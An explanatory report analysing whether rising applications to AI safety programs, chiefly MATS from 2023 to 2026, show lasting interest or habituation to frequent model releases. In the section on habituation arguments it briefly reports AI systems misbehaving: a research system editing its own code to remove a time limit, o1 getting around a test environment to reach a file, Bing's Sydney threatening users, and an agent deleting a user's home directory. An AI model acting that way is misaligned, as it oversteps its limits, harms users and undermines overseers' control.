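# Growth in AI safety applicants and entrants after 2023, and whether it shows that interest lasted

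## Routes into AI safety work and the surge of attention in 2022–2023

AI safety work aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through behavior their makers did not intend or through misuse. Some researchers and engineers test models for dangerous behavior and try to build methods that prevent it. Other people work on policy, meaning the laws, standards and company rules for building and releasing AI. The field is young and was tiny until recently. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, includes an estimate that around 300 people were working in 2022 on technical ways to reduce existential risks from AI, which are risks that threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future.

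The subject became front-page news in late 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT, then the stronger GPT-4, and in May 2023 several hundred scientists and executives publicly warned that AI might cause human extinction. Companies have kept releasing stronger models since then, and by 2026 a new model was setting a record every couple of months. The surge of attention drew newcomers into AI safety, but they may have stopped coming once new models became routine. One reason to expect this is habituation, a weakening response to a repeated stimulus.

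### Technical and policy work

Most technical work falls somewhere between experiment and theory. Experimenters write code and test existing models. They might check whether a model can do something dangerous, as the evaluation group METR did with GPT-4, or study its internal workings to find out why it gives the answers it does (interpretability). Others design safeguards meant to hold even if the model is unsafe (control). There are fewer jobs for theorists, who prove theorems and reason about systems that do not exist yet. The employers are AI companies, universities and independent nonprofits, mainly in the San Francisco Bay Area and London.

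Policy researchers study questions such as which tests a company should run before it releases a model, or how governments should oversee the computing power that AI needs. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* cites the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank whose researchers took up AI policy in 2019, when few policymakers were thinking about it. Their work included export controls on AI hardware, and they later testified to Congress on the subject. Others work on policy inside government, as congressional staff or in agencies such as the Commerce Department, which administers US controls on chip exports. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* describes implementing a policy as often a bigger bottleneck than coming up with it. It also warns of long hours and low job security, and notes that most federal jobs require US citizenship.

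### From introductory course to first job

Newcomers often start with an introductory course. BlueDot Impact, which grew out of Cambridge reading groups, offers several online. Its *AGI Strategy* course takes 25 hours, over either five days or five weeks. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most intellectual work about as well as people can.) The five-week version involves three hours of reading and writing a week and a two-hour video discussion with about eight others. *Technical AI Safety* takes 30 hours and *Frontier AI Governance* takes 40. The strategy and governance courses are free. They are training rather than paid work, although BlueDot has separate grants for people who want to change careers. Someone with a full-time job can take the five-week course in the evenings and gives up little if they then lose interest.

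University students can also enter the field through student groups. MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* advertises an eight-week reading group in which about ten people meet weekly with two facilitators. The group provides dinner and sets no homework. Anyone who has finished it, or done comparable work elsewhere, can apply for membership with a form that takes about an hour. Members get an office open day and night, computing resources and weekly research discussions. Between semesters, the group also helps run a bootcamp where participants learn to reproduce machine-learning papers.

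A more demanding next step is SPAR, a remote program run by Kairos, an organization that supports student groups. Early-career participants work with an experienced researcher on a three-month project, typically for 5 to 20 hours a week.

A full-time fellowship is a selective program of research or policy work under a mentor. Fellows are paid, but they have to leave a job or rearrange a degree to take part. One of the main examples is MATS, a research program that places fellows with mentors from AI companies and safety organizations. Its winter 2027 round offered 12 weeks, from January 19 to April 10, at $6,400 a month, or $19,200 in all, plus free housing and food. In describing its summer 2026 round, MATS said that about three-quarters of fellows go on to a funded extension of six to twelve months, so a typical fellow is away from other work for most of a year.

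AI companies also run fellowships. Anthropic offered fellows starting in May and July 2026 a stipend of $3,850 a week for four months of full-time research. MATS pays about $1,600 a week and provides free room and board. Anthropic doesn't guarantee fellows a job afterwards, but more than 40% of its earlier fellows received a full-time offer. 80,000 Hours recommends fellowships as one of the best ways into policy work, but notes that many require an advanced degree.

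At this stage it becomes harder to say what counts as "AI safety". The MATS tracks now include biosecurity and founding new organizations. Anthropic's January 2027 program, as USC Viterbi's *Apply Today* describes it to engineering students, has a track for AI safety and others for machine-learning performance and reinforcement learning, a method of training models by reward. An applicant to the performance track may worry a great deal about AI risk, or may just want to work at Anthropic. Much research that bears on safety is also not labeled as AI safety.

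The last stage is getting a first job, and the time needed varies most here. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move into technical safety from other quantitative fields in less than a year, but tells readers that building the skills may take several years. Most people who lead research have a doctorate. As a rough proxy for pay, its guide notes that the median software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area earned $222,000 in 2020, and suggests that AI roles often pay more than that and universities pay less. The figure is old and covers engineers at every level of seniority, so it is a poor guide to a beginner's salary, but it does show that a technical entrant who succeeds need not give up a good income.

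Few people have to pass through every stage. A strong software engineer can apply for some research jobs straight away, with no background in machine learning, and MATS takes people from mathematics, physics and policy research. The sequence still helps in interpreting the numbers, because each step requires more from the entrant than the one before. For example, a full introductory course takes less time than one week of an Anthropic fellowship.

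### The surge and the releases that followed

Three dates mark the surge:

- November 30, 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. It soon set records as the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to HISTORY.com's editors (2025), in *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*.
- March 14, 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4 and reported top-level scores on standardized tests, the bar exam among them. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, placed the launch in an increasingly heated race among technology companies.
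- May 30, 2023: The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. As Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) records, the signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

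People at the time linked the worry to the new chatbots. O'Brien (2023) wrote in *Experts*, an Associated Press report on the statement, that fears of AI systems running wild had intensified with the latest generation of systems. 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* says interest in regulating AI grew in late 2022 and 2023, particularly after the release of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

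Some routes into AI safety work predate the surge. BlueDot Impact's *About us* dates its first reading groups to 2021 and its first AI safety course to 2022. Nyandoro's *Undergraduates Ramp Up Harvard AI Safety Team* reported in March 2023 that Harvard's student group was expanding amid public concern. The group was then about a year old, and its founder traced the idea for it to arguments encountered while doing machine-learning research. Some growth was therefore under way before most people had heard of ChatGPT, so the surge cannot account for every later applicant.

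For what came afterwards, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, offers a convenient yardstick. Its Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into a single score. These are the models that took the lead on it between March 2023 and June 2026, apart from GPT-4 Turbo, o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, which each raised the record by only about a point or less:

| Release date | Model | Developer | Score |
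|---|---|---|---|
| March 14, 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126 |
| February 29, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 127 |
| May 13, 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 129 |
| June 20, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130 |
| September 12, 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 137 |
| December 17, 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 143 |
| March 31, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 145 |
| April 16, 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147 |
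| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150 |
| November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153 |
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155 |
| February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156 |
| March 5, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 159 |
| April 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 162 |
| June 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162 |

New models became routine in the sense that the leading model began to change often. GPT-4 led for roughly a year. The next-longest run, by o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of lead since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

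Taken together, new model releases did not become less impressive. GPT-4 scored about 13 points above the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which belonged to the generation of models behind the original ChatGPT. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. No single release since then has raised the record by much more than three points, but releases come so quickly that the record has climbed by about 14 points a year. Each year's gain is therefore about as large as the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, although people who followed every launch saw it as a long run of small steps.

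These dates are hard to compare with application figures for two reasons. The first is that the scores have wide margins of error, so it is often uncertain when one model overtook another. Claude 3 Opus, for example, passed GPT-4 by a third of a point, with margins of several points on either side. The second and bigger problem is that a new record comes every seven weeks or so. Nearly every application window therefore opens shortly after a release, which makes it hard to attribute a rise in applicants to any one release. MATS, for example, opened applications for its summer 2026 round on December 16, 2025, four weeks after Gemini 3 Pro came out and five days after GPT-5.2 Pro, and closed them on January 18, 2026.

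### Applicant counts as a measure of interest

When the Center for AI Safety published its statement, it cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. Answering a poll question takes a few seconds and doesn't commit the respondent to doing anything.

Applying to a fellowship, by contrast, can take hours of work. The first stage of the winter 2027 application to MATS took a few hours. Applicants wrote two answers of roughly 200 to 600 words each, sat a 20-minute reasoning test and named two references. Those who reached the coding assessment for experimental research spent another three to five hours on it, and could still face interviews and further work tests. Someone whose concern had faded would probably not finish this process, or even start it. Applicant counts are therefore a tempting measure of interest, because they record something that took people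 effort.

The effort of applying varies, though, even within one program. For summer 2026, MATS shortened its form so that most people could finish in one or two hours, which can attract people a longer form would have put off. MATS also encourages rejected candidates to reapply, and some get in only after many attempts, so adding up applications from several rounds counts some people more than once. The time applicants commit to varies even more between programs, since a free 25-hour course takes far less than a four-month fellowship.

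Most of the counts also come from the programs themselves, because only they hold the application records. But these programs recruit participants and raise money partly by citing their growth. Their definitions can also be loose. BlueDot Impact's page for its AGI strategy course lists "10,000+ alumni" in one place and 12,000 people trained in another. Both may be right if some people didn't finish their course or if one number is older, but readers can't tell. Programs also have little reason to announce a fall in applications, so a year missing from a published series may be one when applications fell.

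## What habituation means and what it predicts about recruitment

Habituation is one of the simplest kinds of learning: an animal responds less to a stimulus as it is repeated. A cat may turn its head when a bell rings, but if the bell keeps ringing, the cat turns less often and less far. Davis and Egger, in *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, use this example to distinguish habituation from tired muscles and dulled hearing, which could produce the same change. If a mouse runs past and the bell rings again, the cat may turn as it did at first. Its ears and neck still work, so the change must have happened elsewhere in the nervous system. Psychologists call this return of the response dishabituation.

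The usual definition goes back to a 1966 review by Thompson and Spencer, who listed nine features of habituation. Rankin and colleagues revised the list in 2009 and extended it to ten. *Optogenetically induced cellular habituation in non-neuronal cells* calls the revised list the gold standard for defining habituation in organisms. These features matter most for AI:

- **Decline:** The response usually weakens quickly at first and then more slowly.
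- **Recovery:** If the stimulus stops for a while, the response comes back. The version of the list in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* adds that it may come back only in part.
- **Frequency:** The more often the stimulus comes, the faster the response fades.
- **Strength:** Responses to weak stimuli fade fastest. A very strong stimulus may produce no significant habituation.
- **Generalization:** The weakened response carries over to other stimuli.
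- **Dishabituation:** A different stimulus, usually a strong one, brings the response back, though less well each time someone repeats it.

If people respond to new AI models in this way, they should have habituated quickly to the releases since 2024, because these came often and most were small improvements. Before that, GPT-4 had remained the leading model for a long time, and a pause like that lets a response recover. A new kind of system, such as an agent that acts on a user's computer, might make people pay attention again.

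Someone could explain a fall in applications by habituation and a rise by dishabituation, so no result would count against the theory. To test it, they would have to say in advance which releases were more of the same and which were something new.

Repetition can also strengthen a response. Groves and Thompson proposed in 1970 that an intense stimulus sets off two processes at once, habituation, which weakens the response, and sensitization, which strengthens it. The observed response is the net result of both. A person could therefore grow more alarmed with each release, at least for a time. The spacing of stimuli also matters. In experiments that Davis published in 1970, responses fell fastest when the stimuli came close together, but when Davis later tested all the animals at the same interval, the responses of those trained with long gaps had fallen more. By analogy, applications might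 dip during a rapid run of releases without any lasting loss of interest.

The analogy is loose, because these experiments measured reflexes and applying for a fellowship is a deliberate choice. The reason for habituating may carry over better. *Habituation as optimal filtering* gives the example of *Mimosa*, a plant that closes its leaflets when something touches it. Closed leaflets interfere with photosynthesis, so the plant benefits from reopening them when the touch is only rain. Similarly, someone who has watched many AI models come out without a disaster may decide that the next one isn't worth upending a career for. How reasonable that is depends on what worried them. Harmless releases are good evidence that today's models are safe to release, but much weaker evidence about the more capable systems that could threaten human survival.

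### Other ways for a response to weaken

Public interest can fade without any habituation. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" in how Americans treat domestic problems. Experts or interest groups may worry about a problem before the public does. Then a dramatic series of events alarms people about it, and at first they feel confident that someone can solve it. As they learn what they would have to give up for a solution, their interest declines, and another issue usually takes the problem's place. The problem then gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals.

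Downs thought some people lose interest because they get discouraged, some because the problem feels threatening and they avoid thinking about it, and others because they get bored. Only boredom resembles habituation. The cycle also doesn't need a repeated stimulus, since interest in a problem could fade after a single crisis. AI may not fit the cycle well, because Downs expected the cycle mainly for problems that have no exciting qualities or have lost them, and AI companies produce something new and exciting every few weeks.

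Downs's account matters for recruitment because he observed that organizations founded while a problem has the public's attention "almost always persist" after the attention moves on. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested this with US government records. They coded 2,071 events between 1933 and 1982 in which the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization, and sorted them by policy area and decade. In the five areas where they could compare activity before and after the busiest decade, it averaged 66% higher afterwards. The government also tended to create more new organizations after the peak, so the increase did not come only from reorganizing old ones.

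Fellowships depend on donors and employers rather than Congress, and less than a decade has passed since ChatGPT's release. Still, the finding makes it plausible that AI safety programs founded or enlarged during the 2023 surge could keep growing after most people stopped thinking about the subject.

Fatigue is also distinct from habituation. Communications of the ACM's *AI Fatigue* describes the strain of keeping up with AI and the anxiety of always feeling behind, and says that students and early-career researchers are particularly affected. Many fellowship applicants come from these groups. An exhausted student might not apply despite being as worried about AI as ever, so a fall in applications wouldn't necessarily mean a fall in concern.

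People may also stop trusting whoever gives the warnings. In *Against the Generalized Anti-Caution*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a doctor who warns a patient against taking 100 mg of an experimental drug. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor warns against going higher, but the patient takes 250 mg and is fine again. After enough of this, the patient ignores the doctor, even though some dose may well be dangerous. Repetition weakens the response here too, but it does so by making the doctor seem unreliable, so a new warning from someone else might still work.

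### The argument from recruitment

Several writers claim that people get used to advances in AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that after some initial shock "most of us are pretty used to it". He was writing about amazement rather than fear. His example was that people who marveled at a well-written paragraph soon wonder when AI will write a novel. Ganuthula, Balaraman and Vohra (2025) argue similarly that users' satisfaction lags behind technical progress because users quickly come to expect each new ability. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, disagreed with Altman in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He thinks that people mostly ignore AI because they are busy, and tell themselves they are used to it so they can get on with their day.

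Others have made the same claim about signs of danger. In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, written when o1 was OpenAI's newest release, Alexander concludes that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". Alexander's examples are a research system that edited its own code to remove a time limit and o1, which got around a badly configured test environment to reach a file. Such behavior once sounded like a sign of disaster, but each case had a dull technical explanation.

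In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern makes a similar point about Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users. People found the threats funny because Sydney could not carry them out, and by the time later models showed similar behavior, it was no longer news. Gwern compares this to how industrial accidents happen after staff see a fault, nothing bad follows, and they learn to work around it.

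*The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that society learns to ignore an alarm before the technology justifies it, because the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early and others rightly dismiss it. The essay is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that one of the company's models was sentient. It also describes AI researchers as "inoculated against concern". If that were true of people considering a career in the field, it should have affected recruitment.

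All of these writers argue from examples, and none of them discusses applications to AI safety programs. People who do publish application figures use them to make other points. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, for example, Ryan Kidd of MATS notes that applications for its fellowship are growing 1.8-fold a year while the number of researchers at work grows only 1.25-fold. Kidd's conclusion is that the field needs more people to found organizations. Nobody seems to have used recruitment as evidence against habituation, so the following argument is a reconstruction:

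1. If people had become habituated to new AI models, recruitment into AI safety would have fallen or stalled after 2023.
2. Recruitment rose.
3. The rise came from new interest, not from people who became interested in 2022–2023 and acted on it later.
4. Nothing else explains the rise, such as more advertising or a lack of other jobs.
5. The new recruits went on to make real commitments, such as taking jobs in the field.
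6. Therefore, interest in AI safety did not fade.

Premise 1, that habituation lowers recruitment, holds only if everything else stays the same, so a rise in recruitment does not rule out habituation on its own. The argument also has to exclude a delayed effect and other causes. The premise about commitment is needed because a large number of casual applications would not show deep interest.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion covers only people who might work on AI safety, and the general public could still have lost interest.

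### Growth with a weakening response

The weakest part of premise 1 is its silence about the size of the audience. Take an invented program that more people hear about each year:

| Year | People who hear of the program | Share who apply | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 30% | 600 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 22% | 880 |

Applications more than double, even though the share of people who apply falls by almost half. The number of applicants is the audience size multiplied by that share, so when a program's audience doubles, applications fall only if the share falls by more than half. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that interest was growing strongly.

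The third column doesn't show that people became habituated, either. Suppose the original 1,000 people apply at the same 40% rate every year, the 1,000 who join the audience in year 2 apply at 20%, and the 2,000 who join in year 3 apply at 14%. That gives 400 applicants in year 1, 600 in year 2 (400 + 200) and 880 in year 3 (400 + 200 + 280), which are the totals in the table. Nobody's response has weakened in this example, and the average rate falls only because the program reaches people who were less interested to begin with.

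Real audiences do change in this way. *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* says that MATS advertised its summer 2023 round more widely than before, through a tweet and a mention on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. MATS expected this to lower the average quality of applicants somewhat. When it published the post, applications were still open and the advertising had not yet brought in a massive influx. MATS chose to widen its audience for reasons unrelated to how people felt about the latest model.

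Applicant counts alone cannot separate the two explanations, because a program would also need to know how many people heard of it and how the same people responded in different years.

### Individuals, the public and likely applicants

Habituation in the strict sense means that the same person reacts less to the tenth AI release than to the first. When people say that "the public" has got used to AI, they are usually describing an average reaction, which can also change because different people are now talking.

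The evidence about the public is mixed. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) found that negative reactions to generative AI became less common over time and took this as a sign of growing comfort. But people may also complain less because they no longer care enough to post. According to *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), the share of Reddit discussion that raised trust and safety concerns fell by 5.8 percentage points after OpenAI released GPT-4o, while the share about the gap between what users expected and what they got rose by 19.4 points. Complaints about the product may have crowded out discussion of safety. A comparison before and after one release also can't show how people respond to repeated releases.

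*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), by contrast, found that some kinds of complaint about AI harms on social media spiked after particular releases and updates, and that concern about the privacy and security of AI agents rose rapidly. One user reported that an agent had deleted their home directory. This pattern would fit dishabituation, if people who had grown used to chatbots were reacting to systems that can act on their own. It could equally be a sensible response to a new danger. Worry about lost files is also different from worry about human extinction.

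A weak reaction to a single release is little evidence of habituation. In *A.I. as normal technology (derogatory)*, Read observed that many users seemed "bored or annoyed" by GPT-5. But Read also considered it a fairly normal upgrade, and people can be bored by a modest improvement without being habituated.

People likely to apply to a fellowship are such a small part of the public that their interest in AI safety and the public's can move in opposite directions. In a country of 100 million adults where 10,000 would consider applying, another 5,000 would increase the pool by half but raise its share of adults by only 0.005 percentage points, which is too little for any poll to detect. Half the country could stop worrying about AI in the same year without the programs losing any applicants.

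It's hard to predict whether this small group would habituate faster or slower than the public. Its members follow AI closely and hear about nearly every release, and frequent exposure speeds up habituation. But they are also better able to see what a new model can do, so a release that looks minor to most people may strike them as a serious advance. Application counts are better evidence about this group than about the public, because its members are the ones who apply.

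### How much growth should change one's mind

Growth in applications can be evidence against habituation without disproving it. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely growth would be if people had habituated, compared with how likely it would be if they had not. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

Suppose someone starts out thinking that habituation is as likely as not. They put the probability of growth at 0.3 if people have habituated, since the audience might have expanded anyway. They put it at 0.6 if people have not, since programs can shrink for reasons of their own. They then learn that applications grew. The probability of habituation becomes:

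(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.15 ÷ 0.45 = 1/3

The evidence has lowered their confidence in habituation from one half to one third, a real drop but far from a refutation. Someone who began 80% confident would still be about 67% confident. These inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If programs advertised so heavily that growth had a probability of 0.5 even under habituation, someone who started at one half would only come down to about 45%.

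Repeating the calculation for every program that grew would be valid only if the programs were independent of one another. In that case, a second program would lower the probability to one fifth and a third would lower it to one ninth. But many of the same people apply to several programs, and one popular video can lead people to apply to all of them. If two programs always grew and shrank together, the second would add no information.

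Selective reporting weakens the evidence further. If five independent programs published their figures only when they grew, at least one would report growth 83% of the time under habituation and 99% of the time without it. Learning only that some program had reported growth should lower the probability of habituation from 50% to about 46%. A complete series from one program, including any bad years, is stronger evidence than a collection of announcements from programs that did well.

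### What to look for in the figures

The calculation considers only whether people habituated or not, and leaves out delay, which could occur in either case. Someone who became worried in 2023 might finish a degree and apply in 2025 without having cared about any model released in between. Applications would then keep rising for a while even if new releases had stopped drawing anyone in.

Total applications therefore can't separate the explanations. The number of first-time applicants, which leaves out people who reapply, is more informative, particularly if programs ask when their interest began. Entries into jobs show commitment, but they come later and depend on how many jobs there are. The table assumes that the audience, the programs' advertising and the supply of jobs stay roughly the same:

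| Explanation | Applicants | First-time applicants | Job entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Fall or level off as releases continue, perhaps with a recovery after a pause or a new kind of system | Fall early, so that repeat applicants make up more of the total | Fall or level off some time after applications do |
| Delayed effect | Rise for some years after 2023, then fall as the people from the surge finish applying | Rise at first, but most became interested in 2022–2023; fall later | Rise after applications do, then fall once the people from the surge have found jobs or given up |
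| Lasting interest | Stay high or keep rising | Keep arriving in large numbers, with a growing share who became interested after 2023 | Stay high or keep rising, and include people who became interested after 2023 |

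## Applications to the MATS research program from 2023 to 2026

MATS applicant counts exist for all seven rounds from summer 2023 to summer 2026, so no weak round is missing. Applications rose almost fivefold over the period. The problems with the data are too small to explain the whole rise, but MATS may have counted applicants differently in 2026, so it is much less clear that applications were still growing by then.

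### How MATS selects fellows

MATS began as a pilot with five participants. Ryan Kidd, a pilot participant who now co-directs the program, told the podcast Into AI Safety that all five came from the first run of the course that later became BlueDot Impact. Outsiders could first apply in summer 2022. That round had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*.

For most of its history, MATS let mentors choose their own fellows. Each mentor, or group of mentors with a shared research agenda, runs a "stream" and used to review everyone who applied to it. In summer 2023, most mentors set applicants difficult questions and tasks. Some streams accepted nearly a third of their applicants, while one mentor found nobody good enough and took no fellows. MATS knew the difficult applications would discourage some promising people, but it preferred to risk rejecting a strong applicant rather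 than admitting a weak one.

For summer 2026 MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time, in three stages. Applicants first described their background and motivation and chose broad research tracks, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short. Language models then scored the remaining applications. On the experimental track, half of the score depended on research skills, 35% on technical skills and 15% on soft skills, with less credit for research far from the streams' subjects. Only the people who did well at this point could apply to particular streams, whose mentors ranked them. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers:

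| Stage, summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Could apply to particular streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Almost two-thirds of the applicants therefore never got to choose a mentor. In earlier rounds, choosing one was part of applying.

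### Seven rounds of applications

The figures for the first two rounds come from retrospectives by MATS staff, including *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. The other five come from *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, part of an analysis MATS did while redesigning its selection process. The last column compares each round with the same season a year earlier.

| Round | Applicants | Growth factor |
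|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 461 | – |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | – |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | 2.57 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 2.05 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 1.23 |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | 1.48 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 1.52 |

Every winter round drew fewer applicants than the summer before it. Applications fell 26% from summer 2024 to the following winter, but this does not show that interest in AI safety had collapsed. That winter's 878 applicants were twice as many as the previous winter's, and the next summer set a new record. The most likely reason for the pattern is the academic calendar. About a third of the fellows in summer 2023 were students, who can spend a summer in Berkeley more easily than a winter term.

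Record-keeping may also explain part of the drop in late 2024. MATS's *Program Overview* shows that people applying for the summer program in early 2024 could also apply for winter 2024–25. MATS may have counted some of those early winter applications in the summer total.

Comparing different seasons can also exaggerate growth. In its analysis, MATS compares the 2,210 applicants for summer 2026 with the 878 for winter 2024–25 and describes the new pool as about twice as large. It was 2.5 times as large, but the increase from the previous summer was about 50%.

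### The average rate of growth

Applications grew by a factor of 4.79 between summer 2023 and summer 2026. To find the average yearly factor over three years, take the cube root:

(2,210 ÷ 461)^(1/3) ≈ 1.69

Starting from summer 2024 gives a much lower figure, using the square root because only two years have passed:

(2,210 ÷ 1,184)^(1/2) ≈ 1.37

The two growth rates differ because applications more than doubled between the summers of 2023 and 2024 and have grown more slowly since. A program's applications double in about 16 months if they grow by a factor of 1.69 a year, and in more than two years if the factor is 1.37. Winter applications, which cover a shorter period, grew by an average factor of 1.74 a year.

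Kidd gave a similar estimate in a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Kidd said applications had been growing by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 a year, "depending upon how you slice it", and guessed that growth would continue at about 1.5. Applications for summer 2026 were still open at the time. The final count was 2,210, very close to the 2,181 that Kidd's guess implies when applied to the previous summer's total.

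Kidd's earlier post on founders gives a higher estimate of 1.8, but the difference may only reflect different dates, since growth from summer 2023 to summer 2025 averaged 1.78 a year. Kidd didn't show the calculation behind either estimate, and both use the same program's records, so the agreement is more a check on the arithmetic than independent evidence of growth.

### Earlier and later rounds

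In a comment on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd put the acceptance rate for summer 2022 at 33%. With 31 fellows, this implies about 94 applicants, or somewhat more if some people turned down their places. Applications would then have grown about fivefold by summer 2023, the fastest growth in the program's history.

The 2022 round took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the surge of attention that followed may explain part of that increase. But MATS had only just opened to the public, and a new program can grow quickly simply because people find out it exists, so one early data point isn't enough to separate the two effects.

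MATS has also run an autumn round since then. MATS's *Autumn 2026* gives its dates as September 28 to December 4, but no applicant count. In May 2026, before applications closed, MATS expected at least as many applicants as in the summer. That was a planning assumption, so the series shouldn't include it as a result.

The new autumn round will make future comparisons harder. MATS now runs three rounds a year instead of two, so people who would have waited for winter can apply in autumn. A smaller winter pool in 2027 could therefore reflect applicants spreading over more rounds rather than a fall in interest. Adding up the whole year's applications would overstate interest, because more people would be counted twice.

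### What counts as an application

The most serious doubt about the series concerns its last increase, from 1,454 applicants in summer 2025 to 2,210 in summer 2026. MATS describes both figures as "completed applications". For 2026, this seems to include everyone who finished the first stage, since removing seven duplicate entries from the figure leaves the 2,203 people at the top of the selection table.

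For 2025, it probably means something narrower. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd gave two acceptance rates for that summer: 4.3% of the people who submitted the first-stage form, and about 7% of those who completed every stage. MATS had 98 fellows that summer. Dividing 98 by each rate gives:

- 98 ÷ 0.043 ≈ 2,280 people who submitted the first form
- 98 ÷ 0.07 = 1,400 people who completed every stage

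The published count of 1,454 is close to the number of applicants who completed every stage. If it counts only those applicants, the summer 2026 figure of 2,203 is more fairly compared with the roughly 2,280 people who applied at the first stage of the earlier round. Applications would then have been flat, and the apparent 52% growth would come from a change in what MATS counted.

This inference could be wrong. The first-stage forms may have differed between the two years, in which case those totals aren't quite comparable either. Counting only the people who applied to particular streams (804 in 2026) wouldn't solve the problem, because MATS had already turned away most of the others before they could apply to one. Growth from 2025 to 2026 could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 50%.

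The doubt extends to earlier years, because nobody outside MATS knows how many people started an application and gave up. A pessimistic assumption gives a rough lower estimate. Suppose that in both 2023 and 2024 the first-stage total exceeded the published count by the same proportion as in 2025, about 57%. The corrected summer figures would be:

| Summer | Published count | First-stage applicants under this assumption |
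|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 461 | about 720 |
| 2024 | 1,184 | about 1,860 |
| 2025 | 1,454 | about 2,280 |
| 2026 | 2,210 | 2,203 |

Applications would still have tripled since 2023, growing by an average of about 45% a year. From 2024 to 2026, however, they would have grown by an average of only 9% a year, and all of that growth would have come before summer 2025.

Some evidence suggests that the correction for 2024 should not be so large. In a June 2024 talk, *AI Safety Fieldbuilding*, Kidd reported 1,221 applications for that summer, only 3% more than the 1,184 in the later analysis. If the higher number included everyone who submitted a first form, few people dropped out that year and the large increase came between 2024 and 2025. But Kidd may have counted completed applications, as the later analysis did, and included a few duplicates that MATS later removed.

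The MATS figures support the claim that recruitment rose after 2023. They are weaker evidence against a recent leveling-off, which is one effect expected from habituation. MATS could settle whether recruitment has leveled off by publishing first-stage and final-stage totals for every round.

### Other faults in the records

MATS (2026), the overview of the selection analysis, is dated May 10 and names no author. It lists duplicate entries in each of the five rounds, from 3 in winter 2024–25 to 24 in summer 2025. Even the 24 were less than 2% of that round's applicants, so duplicates have little effect on the growth rates. Repeat applications across rounds are a separate issue, and about a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before.

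The analysis also contradicts itself about applicants' education. Its text describes a growing share whose highest degree is a bachelor's and a shrinking share with doctorates. Its table has the opposite trend for the first four rounds:

| Round | Doctorate | Master's | Bachelor's | No college | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 20% | 32% | 44% | 2% | 98% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 24% | 34% | 38% | 2% | 98% |
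| Summer 2025 | 27% | 33% | 36% | 2% | 98% |
| Winter 2026 | 28% | 36% | 35% | 2% | 101% |
| Summer 2026 | 8% | 32% | 35% | 0% | 75% |

The doctoral share in the table then drops to 8% in summer 2026, but the shares for that round add up to only 75%, while those for the other rounds come within a couple of points of 100%. The missing quarter may be applicants whose education MATS had not recorded. If they all had doctorates, the doctoral share would be 33%, continuing its earlier rise. The table therefore can't show whether the latest applicants were less academically experienced than earlier ones.

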